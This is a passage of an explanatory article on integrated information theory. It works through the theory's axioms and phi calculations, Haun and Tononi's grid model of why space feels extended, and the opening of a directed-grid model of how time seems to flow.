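# How integrated information theory explains the feel of space and the flow of time, and what this implies for grid-like chips

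## What integrated information theory says an experience is

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004 and has since revised several times with colleagues. Its central claim is that an experience is the structure of causes and effects that a physical system, such as part of a brain, specifies over itself in its current state. IIT starts from the features of experience and works out what kind of physical system could underlie them, whereas most work on consciousness starts from the brain and looks for what accompanies being conscious. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, describe IIT as the only theory that takes this approach. It has drawn considerable controversy.

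Two papers apply the theory to particular qualities of experience. In 2019 Andrew Haun and Tononi asked why space feels extended, for example why the sky looks spread out. Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024), in *Why does time feel the way it does?*, asked why time feels as if it flows. They focused on the short present in which someone listening to a melody still experiences the last few notes, slipping away, along with the current one. They set aside clock time and how fast time seems to pass. Both papers' questions are separate from how the brain estimates distances and durations, such as how far away a cup is or how long a traffic light has been red. A scientist can study how the brain makes those estimates, and how accurately, without addressing what space and time feel like.

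### What every experience has in common

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) set out the current version of the theory in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They begin with the existence of experience, which nobody can doubt without experiencing the doubt, and add five properties, called axioms, that they take to hold of every conceivable experience. They pair each axiom with a postulate, which is a matching requirement on the substrate. In IIT, a substrate is a set of interacting physical units, such as neurons or circuit elements, in a definite state.

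- *Existence*: there is an experience, so the units of its substrate must have causes and produce effects.
- *Intrinsicality*: an experience exists for itself, so the substrate must have causes and effects within itself.
- *Information*: an experience is this specific one, so the substrate in its current state must select one specific cause and one specific effect.
- *Integration*: an experience is a whole, so the substrate must select that cause and effect as a whole, in a way that separate parts could not match.
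- *Exclusion*: an experience has definite contents, so its substrate must consist of a definite set of units, with none missing and none to spare.
- *Composition*: an experience has parts and relations among them, so subsets of the units must have causes and effects of their own, and these must be able to overlap.

Exclusion is the odd one out. Barrett and colleagues point out that introspection doesn't make it obvious, though they think it a reasonable assumption.

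Albantakis and colleagues left space and time off the list of axioms because an experience without them involves no contradiction. They rejected the sense of self, mood and several other candidates for the same reason, and add that people do have experiences without these properties in dreams, in meditation or on drugs. *Axioms & Postulates* (Hendren, Grasso and colleagues, 2024) calls such properties accidental, and puts colour and pain in the same class. The axioms alone therefore can't explain why space feels extended. A property that only some experiences have must come from whatever makes one substrate's causes and effects differ from another's. Those differences show up in composition, so the derivations of space and time both depend on it.

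### Units, transitions and cuts

A network of two units, A and B, is enough to show how the calculation works. Each unit is either ON or OFF. At every time step, each unit copies the state the other had one step earlier, and each copy is correct with probability 3/4. The example comes from Tanabe (2026), *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, which studies what one can and cannot learn about a network's integration from its predictions.

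IIT's starting point is the transition probability matrix (TPM), a table that gives the probability of each next state for each current state. For this pair it reads:

| Current state | Next: both ON | Next: only A ON | Next: only B ON | Next: both OFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ON | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |
| Only A ON | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| Only B ON | 0.1875 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
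| Both OFF | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.5625 |

Each entry in the table is the product of two probabilities, one for each unit. If both units are ON, each stays ON with probability 0.75, so both stay ON with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. IIT assumes that, given the current state of the whole system, each unit's next state is independent of the other units' next states, so all its tables factor this way.

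To get the numbers, an experimenter has to intervene, putting the pair into each of its four states in turn and recording what follows. An experimenter who only watched would have blanks for states that rarely occur, and could mistake a common outside influence on A and B for an influence of one on the other. The calculation then gives every starting state the same probability, however often the system visits it in practice.

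A partition is a hypothetical cut that replaces a connection with noise, so the receiving unit gets ON or OFF with equal probability whatever the sending unit's state. If the connection from B to A is cut, for example, A has an even chance of being ON at the next step. If a cut lowers the probability of the effect, the connection contributed to it.

Tanabe shows with an example why a single row of the table isn't enough. Three units are all ON. In one network, they copy each other in a ring. In the other, two copy each other and the third copies itself. From this state, every unit in either network copies an ON, so both networks have the same probability for every possible next state. But a cut between the third unit and the other two makes no difference to the second network, whereas any cut through the ring does make a difference. The difference between the networks appears in the rows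 for the other states.

### Finding the complex

*Integrated Information Theory Wiki* (Hendren, Grasso and colleagues, 2024) divides the computation into six steps, one for existence and one for each of the other five postulates. The first five steps find the set of units that could be conscious, and the sixth works out its structure.

Take a candidate set of units in its current state. For every possible next state, compute

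p × log₂(p / q)

where p is the probability of that next state given the current one, and q is its average probability over all current states. The logarithm measures how far the current state raises the probability above chance. The factor p in front marks down an effect when the probability is spread thinly over many outcomes. The next state with the highest value is the system's effect, and the value itself is its intrinsic information, in units that IIT calls intrinsic bits, or ibits. For the pair with both units ON, the effect is both ON again, at 0.5625 × log₂(0.5625 / 0.25) ≈ 0.658 ibits. The cause comes from a parallel calculation. There the logarithm compares how likely a given previous state makes the current one with chance, and the factor in front is the probability, by Bayes' rule, that the previous state was the one that occurred. In this symmetric pair both sides give the same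 number.

Then come the cuts. For any partition, the loss on the effect side is

φ_e = p × log₂(p / p_cut)

where p_cut is the probability of the same effect after the cut. The loss on the cause side, φ_c, has the same form, and the smaller of the two counts. System integrated information, φ_s, is the loss at the partition that does least damage relative to the number of connections it could affect. William Marshall and colleagues first presented this measure in *System Integrated Information*, also in 2023. In the pair, cutting both connections brings the probability down to 0.25 and costs 0.658 ibits, while cutting one costs 0.329. Per connection that is a tie, and Albantakis and colleagues break ties in favour of the larger absolute loss. So φ_s is about 0.658, the figure that Tanabe reports.

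IIT's candidate for a conscious substrate is a complex, a set of units whose φ_s is higher than that of any set overlapping it. Neither A nor B has any effect on itself, so each alone has a φ_s of zero and the pair is the complex. In a three-unit example from Albantakis and colleagues, two of the units together have a φ_s of 0.17 ibits, compared with 0.13 for all three and 0.04 for one of the two alone. The two-unit set is therefore the complex, and the third unit becomes part of its background conditions.

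The search also covers every grain, meaning every size of unit and every length of time step. One could describe a brain as neurons changing over milliseconds or as groups of neurons changing over longer intervals, and these descriptions generally have different values of φ_s. IIT uses the grain with the highest value, so the investigator does not choose it.

Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) later revised the measure in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*. They argue that a system with only one possible next state has no alternatives to select from, so it cannot make a difference to itself. They therefore add a quantity called intrinsic differentiation, −log₂ p, which is zero when p = 1. The system's intrinsic information, ii, becomes the smaller of this quantity and the older one, over both cause and effect, and φ_s becomes the smallest of φ_c, φ_e and ii. The noisy pair keeps its value of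 0.658 because its differentiation is higher, at 0.830. A pair that copied perfectly would drop from 2 ibits to 0.

Systems that are very reliable, but not perfectly so, also lose much of their integrated information. Albantakis and colleagues calculated 1.74 ibits for a ring of six units, each of which copies its predecessor correctly about 98 per cent of the time. Tanabe's formula for rings under the revised definition gives about 0.16 ibits. The revision doesn't change the other formulas, so it can change which systems are complexes without changing how to calculate a complex's structure.

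### Unfolding its structure

Unfolding a complex means computing what its subsets cause and what causes them. A mechanism is a subset of the units in its current state, considered as something that has a cause and an effect within the system. A purview is the subset of units, in a specified state, that is the mechanism's cause or its effect. To find the effect, one tries every possible purview, replaces everything outside the mechanism with noise, and computes how much of the effect is lost under the mechanism's own minimum partition. The purview with the largest loss wins. The cause comes out the same way, and the mechanism's integrated information is the smaller of the two results:

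φ_d = min(φ_c, φ_e)

A distinction consists of an irreducible mechanism, its cause purview and its effect purview, if the states of the two purviews agree with the cause and effect of the complex as a whole.

Tanabe considers only φ_s for the pair, but the remaining quantities can be calculated with the formulas of Albantakis and colleagues. The first candidate mechanism is A by itself. When A is ON, B is ON at the next step with probability 0.75, compared with 0.5 without A's influence. The loss is 0.75 × log₂(1.5) ≈ 0.439 ibits. A's cause is B's earlier state, with the same value, so φ_d ≈ 0.439 and A is an irreducible mechanism, as is B.

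When A and B are taken together as one mechanism and both are ON, the probability that both are ON next is 0.5625. Splitting the mechanism into A acting on B and B acting on A gives 0.75 × 0.75, which is also 0.5625. The split doesn't change the probability, so φ_d is zero and the mechanism AB is reducible.

The system AB can have a substantial φ_s even though A and B form no joint mechanism, because the two tests cut different things. The system test severs the connections between A and B, on which everything here depends. The mechanism test leaves those connections in place and checks whether A and B do anything jointly that they don't already do one by one. In this pair they can't, because a joint mechanism needs converging influences and each unit has only one input. Albantakis and colleagues describe a two-unit system in which both single units and the pair are irreducible. Neighbouring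 units in a grid can also form joint mechanisms, because their connections overlap.

The last ingredient is the relation, an overlap of the purviews of one or more distinctions over the same units in the same state. Haun and Tononi introduced the idea in their paper on space, and IIT 4.0 changed some details. A relation's integrated information, φ_r, is the smallest result of dividing each distinction's φ_d by the number of different units in its two purviews and multiplying by the number of units in the overlap. A single distinction can relate to itself if its cause and effect overlap. A does, because both its purviews are "B is ON", and φ_r is 0.439. The same goes for B. But A's purviews contain only B and B's contain only A, so no relation links the two distinctions.

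All the distinctions and relations of a complex together make up its Φ-structure, which the papers also call a cause-effect structure. Φ, or "big phi", is the sum of their φ_d and φ_r values. For the pair, Φ is four times 0.439, or about 1.75 ibits.

Wiring can change Φ enormously. In the six-unit ring, only single units are irreducible mechanisms, and Φ is 7.65. Albantakis and colleagues also connected six units of the same kind, in the same state, as a lattice with varied cross-connections. It had 27 distinctions, more than 1.5 million relations and a Φ of 11,452. The computation needed to analyse a system also grows rapidly with the number of units. A system of n units has 2ⁿ − 1 candidate mechanisms, and with six units the number of possible relations is about nine quintillion. Shortcuts exist for counting relations, but a complete analysis is still feasible only for idealised systems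 of a few units.

### The identity claim

IIT's final step is to connect this structure to feeling. According to Albantakis and colleagues, an experience is identical to the Φ-structure of a complex in its current state, not to the complex's units or their activity. The way the distinctions and relations fit together is the quality of the experience, Φ is its quantity, and a property of the structure must explain every property of the experience, with nothing further added. They present this identity as an inference to a good explanation rather than as something they can prove, and many people doubt it. Barrett and colleagues distinguish this strong form of IIT from a weak form limited to finding explanatory correlates of consciousness in particular experimental settings. Both derivations take the strong form as their premise. Given that premise, we can address why space feels extended by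 calculating which substrates have a Φ-structure whose distinctions and relations fit together as the parts of felt space do.

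## Deriving the extendedness of space from an undirected grid

Haun and Tononi (2019), in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, chose space as the first quality to explain because introspection can reveal its structure. When people look at the sky, they can attend to parts of its extent and notice how they fit together, but they can't find parts in its blueness. Haun and Tononi therefore start by describing the parts of spatial experience, then look for a substrate whose Φ-structure fits together in the same way. Their candidate is an undirected grid, a lattice in which each unit influences itself and its neighbours symmetrically. They suspect that grid-like areas towards the back of the cerebral cortex play this role in people.

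### What a blank canvas is like

Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021) describe an exercise in introspection in *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*. An imagined viewer looks at the centre of a large dark screen and reports seeing "a vast, empty canvas". Dashed ovals then flash up: first one, then two that partly overlap, then one inside another, and finally tens at once. With only a few ovals, the viewer can tell where each one is and how it overlaps the others. With tens, the viewer still sees ovals all over the screen but can't give their individual positions. Ellia and colleagues argue that a researcher who relied on reports alone would conclude that the viewer saw only a handful of ovals, and would miss most of the structure of the experience.

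Haun and Tononi use the word "spot" for any part of experienced space that a person can pick out. A spot can lie anywhere and have any size, from a single point to the whole canvas, and doesn't need an outline or a colour of its own. They argue that a bright blot can't appear out of nowhere, because a dark spot of the same size must already have been in that place. On this view, even a blank canvas contains an enormous number of spots. One could object that the spot comes into being only when the blot appears or when someone attends to it. Haun and Tononi accept that attention alters what it picks out, and they treat the existence of unattended spots as an inference.

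What makes the canvas feel extended, on their account, is how the spots relate to each other. They list four properties:

- *Reflexivity*: every spot overlaps itself.
- *Connection*: for any spot, there is another that partly overlaps it, and the part they share is also a spot. Any spot is also the shared part of two larger ones.
- *Fusion*: for any spot, there is another that partly overlaps it, and the two together form a spot. Any spot also consists of two smaller ones that overlap.
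- *Inclusion*: for any spot, there is another that includes it or that it includes.

Inclusion puts the spots in order. If one spot includes a second and the second includes a third, the first includes the third, and two different spots can't include each other. The whole canvas and the points are exceptions to the list, because nothing larger surrounds the canvas and a point has nothing smaller inside it.

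Connection, fusion and inclusion together make up what Haun and Tononi call extendedness. They admit that this description is incomplete because it leaves out depth. No one can see a canvas without colour, but its spatial properties would stay much the same whether it were black, white or red. Felt space doesn't have to be visual, since the body feels extended too, whether the local sensation is touch or pressure.

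### Eight units in a line

To see whether a physical system could have a matching structure, Haun and Tononi simulated a line of eight units, which they labelled A to H. Each unit is ON or OFF. It has a link to itself with weight 1 and a link from each neighbour with weight 1/4. The two end units have only one neighbour each. A unit adds up the weights of those of its inputs that are ON, and this sum s sets the probability that it will be ON at the next step:

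p(ON) = sⁿ / (z + sⁿ)

The threshold z is 1/4 and the exponent n is 5. An interior unit can therefore be in six different situations:

| Unit now | Neighbours ON | Sum s | Probability of being ON next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFF | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OFF | 1 | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| OFF | 2 | 0.5 | 0.111 |
| ON | 0 | 1 | 0.800 |
| ON | 1 | 1.25 | 0.924 |
| ON | 2 | 1.5 | 0.968 |

A unit's own state matters far more than its neighbours' states. An ON unit will probably stay ON even if both neighbours are OFF, while an OFF unit with both neighbours ON has only about one chance in nine of turning ON. Haun and Tononi tried other weights, numbers of links and activation rules, and report that the results did not change qualitatively. They chose these values because the resulting structure was especially clear and easy to describe.

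They then put all eight units in the OFF state to represent the blank canvas. An OFF unit still counts as part of the substrate because it would respond differently to different inputs, and the calculation depends on those differences.

They did not calculate whether the grid is a complex, because they wanted to examine the quality of its structure and not its quantity. When every unit is OFF, the formula gives each unit zero probability of turning ON, so the grid has only one possible next state and its φ_s would be zero under the later revision by Mayner and colleagues. A little spontaneous activity in the units would raise φ_s slightly above zero. This does not affect the distinctions and relations, which the rest of the derivation concerns.

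### Working out one distinction

Haun and Tononi illustrate the calculation with the pair CD. C and D are both OFF, and the calculation determines whether they have a cause and an effect together that they don't have separately.

We compute the effect first, with C and D themselves as the candidate purview and noise in place of every other unit. C will stay OFF unless B turns it ON. B is ON half the time, and then turns C ON with probability 0.004, so C stays OFF with probability 0.998. The same holds for D, with E in place of B. The probability that both stay OFF is 0.998 × 0.998, or about 0.9961.

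Now cut the links between C and D in both directions. C receives noise from D as well as from B. A quarter of the time both of these inputs are ON, and C then turns ON with probability 0.111. C's probability of staying OFF drops to about 0.970, as does D's, and the probability that both stay OFF drops to about 0.9414. The loss is

0.9961 × log₂(0.9961 / 0.9414) ≈ 0.081

This split disrupts the pair least, because any other split would also cut a unit's strong link to itself.

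The other candidate purviews give smaller losses. If the purview is C alone, cutting the link from D to C gives a loss of 0.041. If the purview is CDE, the loss is about 0.046. E's next state depends mostly on E's current state, which lies outside the mechanism, so CD predicts the next state of the three units with a probability of only 0.57. The effect of CD is therefore CD staying OFF, with a loss of 0.081.

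On the cause side, the best purview is again CD in the OFF state. Given that C and D are OFF now, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.791 that both were OFF one step earlier. After the same cut, this probability is 0.828. So the cut makes the cause more probable, which is the opposite of what one would expect from removing a real influence. Haun and Tononi's formula takes the absolute value of the result, so it still counts as a difference of 0.052. The integrated information of the distinction is the smaller of the two values:

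φ = min(0.052, 0.081) = 0.052

The later formula in IIT 4.0 avoids this oddity. Its logarithm compares the probability of the current state given the earlier one, with and without the cut. For this cause and this cut, those probabilities are 0.9961 and 0.9414, the same as on the effect side. The result is 0.791 × log₂(0.9961 / 0.9414), or about 0.064. This differs from the earlier formula's value, but C and D are still an irreducible mechanism.

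### Which mechanisms are irreducible

Haun and Tononi ran the same calculation for all 255 candidate mechanisms and found that 133 are irreducible and 122 are reducible.

The wiring explains this number. Units form a joint mechanism only if their influences converge, and two units have a target in common only if at most one unit lies between them. C and E both influence D, but C and F have no target in common, so separating them makes no difference. In general, a subset is irreducible if its members, taken in order, never skip more than one unit. ABDFGH passes this test, while ABEF fails because it skips both C and D. Of the 255 subsets, 133 pass.

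Only 36 of those 133 are unbroken runs of units, such as CDE, and the other 97 have gaps. A mechanism with a gap can still have an unbroken purview. Haun and Tononi note that BDE and CDF have the same purviews as CDE, so several distinctions can pick out the same stretch of the line.

The larger distinctions, which hold the structure together, are also much weaker than those of single units. By the same formulas, D alone has a φ of about 0.79, mostly because of its strong link to itself, compared with 0.052 for CD. The distinction over the whole grid has a φ of at most 0.006. When all the other units are OFF, noise in a single link between neighbours can turn a unit ON with a probability of only 0.004, so cutting one pair of links makes almost no difference. Haun and Tononi's definitions of the spatial properties depend only on whether a distinction or relation exists, so this weakness doesn't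 affect their counts.

Next come the relations, the overlaps between purviews. BCD and CDE, for instance, both have effects that include C and D staying OFF. The overlap could consist of C, of D or of both. For each option, Haun and Tononi found the cut that does the least damage and added up the losses to the two effects. The overlap over both units had the highest total, so that is the relation. (IIT 4.0 uses the different formula described earlier.)

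A second-order relation links two distinctions, and a third-order relation links three. The grid has 7,976 second-order relations, so about 91 per cent of all possible pairs of distinctions overlap. The reported total of more than 870,000 third-order relations must include more than one for some trios, because 133 distinctions form only 383,306 trios. Presumably an overlap between three causes counts separately from one between, say, two causes and an effect.

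### Connection, fusion and inclusion in the grid

An outside observer can see that C is next to D. The grid has no such view of itself, and its units carry no labels. Any order among its distinctions has to come from the way their purviews overlap. Haun and Tononi therefore checked whether the relations among distinctions have the same pattern as the relations among spots. ("Connection" here is the name of that pattern, and has nothing to do with the links between units.)

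Reflexivity requires each distinction's cause to overlap its effect, and this holds for all 133 distinctions. The cause and effect purviews are identical in 115, differ by one unit in 16, and differ by two units in 2. Because the grid is symmetric, each unit receives input from the same units it influences, with the same weights, so a mechanism's cause and effect tend to involve the same part of the line.

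CDE and DEF illustrate the other three properties. They overlap at D and E, and each has a unit the other lacks. DE is itself a distinction, so CDE and DEF are connected through it. CDE is also the overlap of two larger distinctions, BCDE and CDEF.

Connection also requires that any distinction overlapping both CDE and DEF overlap DE. A distinction over C and F alone would violate this, since it would overlap CDE at C and DEF at F without overlapping DE. The grid has no such distinction because C and F have no common target. The short reach of the links therefore makes overlaps behave like the overlaps of spots.

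The fusion of CDE and DEF is their union, CDEF, which is also a distinction, and anything that overlaps CDEF overlaps at least one of the two. CDE is the fusion of CD and DE. Inclusion is the simplest of the three. CDE includes DE and DE includes D, so CDE includes D.

Haun and Tononi also describe what structures with fewer distinctions would lack. If a substrate specified only the single units, there would be no larger spot for them to be parts of, and the units wouldn't be integrated. If it specified only the whole, the experience could at most be an undifferentiated lump. If it specified the whole and the single units but nothing in between, every point would be inside the canvas, but the points wouldn't be ordered relative to each other. The grid's structure is spatial because it has many intermediate distinctions.

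Haun and Tononi give two sets of counts for the grid's 133 distinctions, and they don't quite agree. In their text, 117 distinctions are extended, one covers the whole grid and 16 are neither connected nor extended, which makes 134, one too many. In a figure caption, 81 distinctions extend both up to larger distinctions and down to smaller ones, 36 extend in only one of these directions and 16 are unconnected. The caption's counts are more reliable because they add up to 133. The 117 in the text is the sum of the caption's 81 and 36.

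The 16 unconnected distinctions each have a purview of a single unit and correspond roughly to points. But 36 distinctions extend only one way, whereas in introspection the only exceptions to extendedness are the whole canvas and the points. Some of the 36 may arise because the line is short and many of its distinctions touch an end. Haun and Tononi conclude that most of the structure satisfies extendedness, and they call such a structure an extension.

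### Region, location, size, boundary and distance

People usually define spatial properties with coordinates or a ruler. A grid has neither from its own point of view, so Haun and Tononi define these properties through the relations they already established.

| Property | For spots in experience | For distinctions in the grid | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | All the spots that a spot includes | All the distinctions that a distinction includes | CD and DE lie in the region of CDE |
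| Location | All the spots that include it | All the distinctions that include it | CDEFG and ABCDEFGH help to locate CDE |
| Size | The number of spots in its region | The number of distinctions in its region | CDEF is larger than CDE |
| Boundary | The smallest spots connected to it | The smallest distinctions connected to it | BC and FG bound CDEF |
| Distance between two spots | The smallest spot that both extend to | The smallest distinction that both extend to | BCDEFG for BC and FG |

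They compare location to a postal address, which places a house within a street, a town and a country. They also give a stricter definition of a region, which includes only what one reaches by repeatedly splitting a distinction into two overlapping parts. By this definition, the region of CDE contains CD and DE but not the single units.

The distinction ABCD reaches the left end of the line, and its only boundary is DE, on the right. It has no boundary on the left because no distinction partly overlaps it and extends beyond A. The distinction over the whole grid has no boundary at all. This fits the visual field, which doesn't seem to end at an edge with more space on the other side.

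The account explains size and distance less well. In an idealised line whose only distinctions are unbroken runs, a run of two units includes 3 runs (counting itself), a run of four includes 10 and a run of eight includes 36. These counts put sizes in the right order, but doubling the length more than triples the count. Haun and Tononi suggest a more precise measure, the number of ways to split a distinction down to its smallest parts, but that number rises even faster. People can see that one line is about twice as long as another, so the account needs a further rule to turn the counts into felt proportions.

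Distance has the same problem. Haun and Tononi define it by the region of the smallest distinction to which both spots extend. *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?* leaves open in a note whether this is a true metric. In a true metric, a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. In the idealised line, the smallest run that contains both AB and DE is ABCDE, which includes 15 runs. The smallest for DE and GH also includes 15. But the smallest for AB and GH is the whole line, which includes 36, so going by way of DE would be shorter, at 30, than going directly. Counting the runs in the region therefore doesn't give a true metric, although counting the units spanned would avoid this failure.

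The definition also measures distance from the far side of one spot to the far side of the other. BC and FG have two units between them, and their distance spans six units. ABC and FGH also have two units between them, but their distance spans the whole grid. The definition gives the smallest stretch of space that contains both spots, which is useful but not quite what people mean by how far apart two things look.

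### Scrambling the links

Haun and Tononi tested whether any network with this many distinctions would yield something that looks like space. They used a network with the same number of units and links as the grid, but connected almost at random. It had more distinctions than the grid, 153 compared with 133, but only one of them was connected both up and down, and none was a fusion in both directions, so none was fully extended. Eighteen had no overlap between their cause and their effect, and most of the others overlapped themselves over only one unit. Haun and Tononi mention that other random networks gave similar results.

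The comparison rules out richness alone as the explanation, since the scrambled network had more distinctions. It doesn't fully isolate the arrangement of the links, because the scrambling also allowed some weights to become negative, so that an ON unit could make another less likely to turn ON. A cleaner control would keep all the weights positive and change only which units they connect. Haun and Tononi also leave for later the general question of which wirings produce an extension. In *Of maps and grids* (2021), Grasso, Haun and Tononi argued that a map that responds to positions in an orderly way but has no lateral links can't account for the extendedness of space.

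### A bright patch and an attended patch

The night sky looks extended with or without stars in it, so if the account is right, the grid's structure should survive a local change in its units' states. Haun and Tononi turned units C, D, E and F ON, as a bright stimulus might, and left the other four OFF.

The same 133 mechanisms remained irreducible, but their relations changed in strength. CDEF's relations with the distinctions inside it, such as CDE and DE, and with its two boundary distinctions, BC and FG, became stronger. Its relations with the larger distinctions that include it became weaker. Haun and Tononi take this to mean that, in experience, the patch stands out more and its location within the rest of space stands out less.

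Haun and Tononi describe the structure as still generally extended, with 75 of the 133 distinctions extended in at least one direction. In the all-OFF grid the number is 117, so a single bright patch removed this property from 42 distinctions. Introspection suggests a smaller loss, since most of the sky around a bright patch still looks extended, but the patch covers half of this very small grid. They also warn that the result can depend strongly on the activation function. For example, if links between active units grew stronger, the distinctions and relations those units specify could gain integrated information.

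Attention is different, because a person can attend to part of an empty screen without anything appearing there. Experiments have found that visual attention increases the gain of neurons that respond to the attended region, meaning they respond more strongly to the same input. To imitate this, Haun and Tononi lowered the threshold z of C, D, E and F by 10 per cent, from 0.25 to 0.225, and left every unit OFF. This only slightly raises the probability that an OFF unit with both neighbours ON turns ON, from 0.111 to 0.122, but many relations became stronger, especially those that involve CDEF, CDE and DEF. Of the 133 distinctions, 112 remained extended in at least one direction.

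In this simulation, the structure changed even though no unit changed its state, because the units would now respond differently to some inputs. According to IIT, the experience would change too. A theory that identified the feeling of space with a pattern of activity would predict a different experience only if the activity changed.

Attending to CDEF strengthened a whole group of distinctions, including CDE, DEF, CD, DE, EF and the single units as well as CDEF itself. Haun and Tononi call such a group a compound distinction, and they argue that what a person picks out as a spot is a compound. They add that connection, fusion and inclusion carry over from single distinctions to compounds, so the description of the blank canvas still applies. But nobody can attend to CDE without also attending to its parts. People can therefore test the match between experience and structure by introspection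 only at the level of compounds, and Haun and Tononi present the match at the level of single distinctions as an inference to the best explanation.

### From a line to a sheet

Visual space has at least two dimensions, and the cortical areas Haun and Tononi have in mind are sheets, so they also modelled a flat grid. Each interior unit links to itself and to six neighbours at the corners of a hexagon. To allow for the extra links, they reduced the lateral weight to 0.0625 and the exponent to 3, and raised the threshold to 0.4125. All the units were OFF.

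Haun and Tononi analysed only a small part of this grid. They state that every contiguous patch specifies a distinction, and their examples have causes and effects over similar sets of units, as on the line. A sample of these distinctions also satisfied connection, fusion and inclusion. This supports the idea that the pattern comes from links between neighbours rather than from anything peculiar to a line. But it is weaker evidence than the results for the line, because they give no complete count for the hexagonal grid and no scrambled version of it.

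A line and a sheet both produce extensions, so something in the structure has to distinguish one dimension from two. Haun and Tononi adapt Henri Lebesgue's covering dimension, an idea from topology. A line can be covered with short overlapping intervals so that no point lies in more than two of them. When small overlapping patches cover a sheet, some points must lie in three. The dimension is this number minus one, so the line has dimension 1 and the sheet has dimension 2.

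An appendix to *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?* translates this into distinctions. Single-unit distinctions serve as points, and extended distinctions serve as intervals or patches. Each extended distinction has a basis, the set of smallest distinctions reached by splitting it repeatedly. For example, the basis of CDEF is CD, DE and EF. A cover of a distinction is a group of extended distinctions that together include exactly its basis, so CDE and DEF form a cover of CDEF. The order of a cover is the largest number of its members that include the same point. This cover has order 2, because both members include D. A refinement replaces the members of a cover with covers of their own. The dimension is the smallest number l such that every cover has a refinement of order l + 1 or less.

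An ideal line with only unbroken runs as distinctions would have a dimension of 1. The simulated line has a dimension of 2. Its small distinctions over units that aren't adjacent, such as BD and CE, give it a shape that Haun and Tononi compare to a long, flat ribbon. Similarly, an ideal hexagonal grid would have a dimension of 2, but they expect an actual one to have a dimension of 3, like a sheet with some thickness.

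The additional dimension comes from the same wiring that creates joint mechanisms. C and E can act together because both influence D, and the same is true in any grid whose units respond jointly to the neighbours on either side. Haun and Tononi leave open whether the visual space people experience has two dimensions, three or something in between, so the additional dimension doesn't yet count for or against the model.

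## Deriving the flow of time from a directed grid

Felt time, like felt space, is spread out. A listener hears several notes of a melody together, for example. But felt time also seems to flow. Comolatti and colleagues use the same method that *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?* applied to space, but they change the wiring to a directed grid, a lattice in which each unit influences one neighbour more strongly than the opposite one. Their 2024 preprint sets out the model and its numbers, and they published the journal version in *iScience* in 2025 under almost the same title.

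### What hearing a melody is like

The preprint's example is the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, which has three quick notes on one pitch and then a lower, longer one. When the fourth note sounds, the listener still has the first three in mind as having just gone by. The silence before the first note is no longer part of the experience, although the listener can recall it. The experienced present therefore has two ends, a "now" where new sounds appear and a "then" where they disappear.

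A moment is any part of this present that a person can pick out. It can be a note, a pause, a note with the pause after it, or two notes with a pause between them. The shortest moments are instants, and the longest is the whole present. Comolatti and colleagues list four properties of moments:

- *Directedness*: every moment points away from itself, in the direction from the now to the then.
- *Directed inclusion*: every moment includes other moments, or other moments include it. In forward inclusion, the smaller moment ends where the larger one ends, on the side of the now. In backward inclusion, both begin at the same instant, on the side of the then.
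- *Directed connection*: every moment partly overlaps a predecessor on the side of the then and a successor on the side of the now. The part they share is also a moment, and every moment is in turn the shared part of two longer ones.
- *Directed fusion*: every moment joins with one that it overlaps to form a longer moment, which covers exactly those two. Every moment also consists of two shorter ones that overlap.

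The stretch from the third note to the fourth is the successor of the stretch from the second note to the third, and the two connect on the third note. They fuse into the stretch from the second note to the fourth, which forward-includes the later stretch and backward-includes the earlier one.

The whole present and the instants are exceptions to the list, as the whole canvas and the points were for space. A moment that reaches the now has no successor, and one that reaches the then has no predecessor. Every other moment has both, in a fixed order, because a moment can't be both the predecessor and the successor of another.

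Comolatti and colleagues hold that these four properties are necessary and sufficient for time to feel as if it flows. They admit that time is harder to examine than space. A person can keep attending to a patch of sky, but attention shifts at a limited speed, and a moment passes before anyone can inspect it. Directedness is the most doubtful of the four properties. Someone could agree that the notes feel ordered and still deny that each moment, taken alone, points anywhere. The derivation requires that each moment does, because it matches each moment with a distinction that has a direction of its own.

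Time flows even without sound, as in the long pauses at the end of Sibelius's Fifth Symphony and in John Cage's silent piece *4′33″*. These silences serve the same purpose as the blank canvas did for space.

### Seven units and a delay line

The model is a line of seven units in the state abcDefG, where capital letters mark units that are ON and small letters mark units that are OFF. The "now" is at the G end and the "then" is at the a end. Each unit links to itself with weight 0.3, to its neighbour on the "then" side with weight 0.6, and to its neighbour on the "now" side with weight 0.1.

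Sound reaches the grid through an input array, a second row of seven units outside the complex. The array works as a delay line, in which a sound enters at the G end and moves one place towards the a end at every step. Each input unit drives the grid unit next to it, so the state abcDefG means that one sound has just arrived and another arrived three steps earlier. If silence follows, the next state is abCdeFg.

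A grid unit follows two rules, and the model uses whichever gives a probability further from one half. Under the first rule, a unit whose state differs from its sensory input flips to match it. The second rule covers the links within the grid:

p(ON) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × Σ Iⱼ wⱼ Iⱼ*))

Here s is the unit's actual present state, Iⱼ is the actual present state of input unit j, and wⱼ is the weight of the link from j. Iⱼ* is the state assigned to unit j when calculating the transition probability matrix (TPM). States are +1 for ON and −1 for OFF.

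The product Iⱼ × Iⱼ* is +1 when the test state of unit j matches its actual state, and −1 when it doesn't. So every input that matches pushes the unit towards the state it already has, and every input that doesn't match pushes it towards the opposite state. A unit in the middle of the line has three inputs: the strong one from the side of the now, its own, and the weak one from the side of the then. That makes eight cases:

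| Inputs that match their actual state | Net weight | Probability that the unit keeps its state |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.0 | 0.731 |
| Strong and own | 0.8 | 0.690 |
| Strong and weak | 0.4 | 0.599 |
| Strong only | 0.2 | 0.550 |
| Own and weak | −0.2 | 0.450 |
| Own only | −0.4 | 0.401 |
| Weak only | −0.8 | 0.310 |
| None | −1.0 | 0.269 |

Comolatti and colleagues say the links "endorse" the state the sound has imposed. They assume that short-term plasticity, a rapid change in the strength of connections between neurons, adjusts the links to each new state before the next one arrives.

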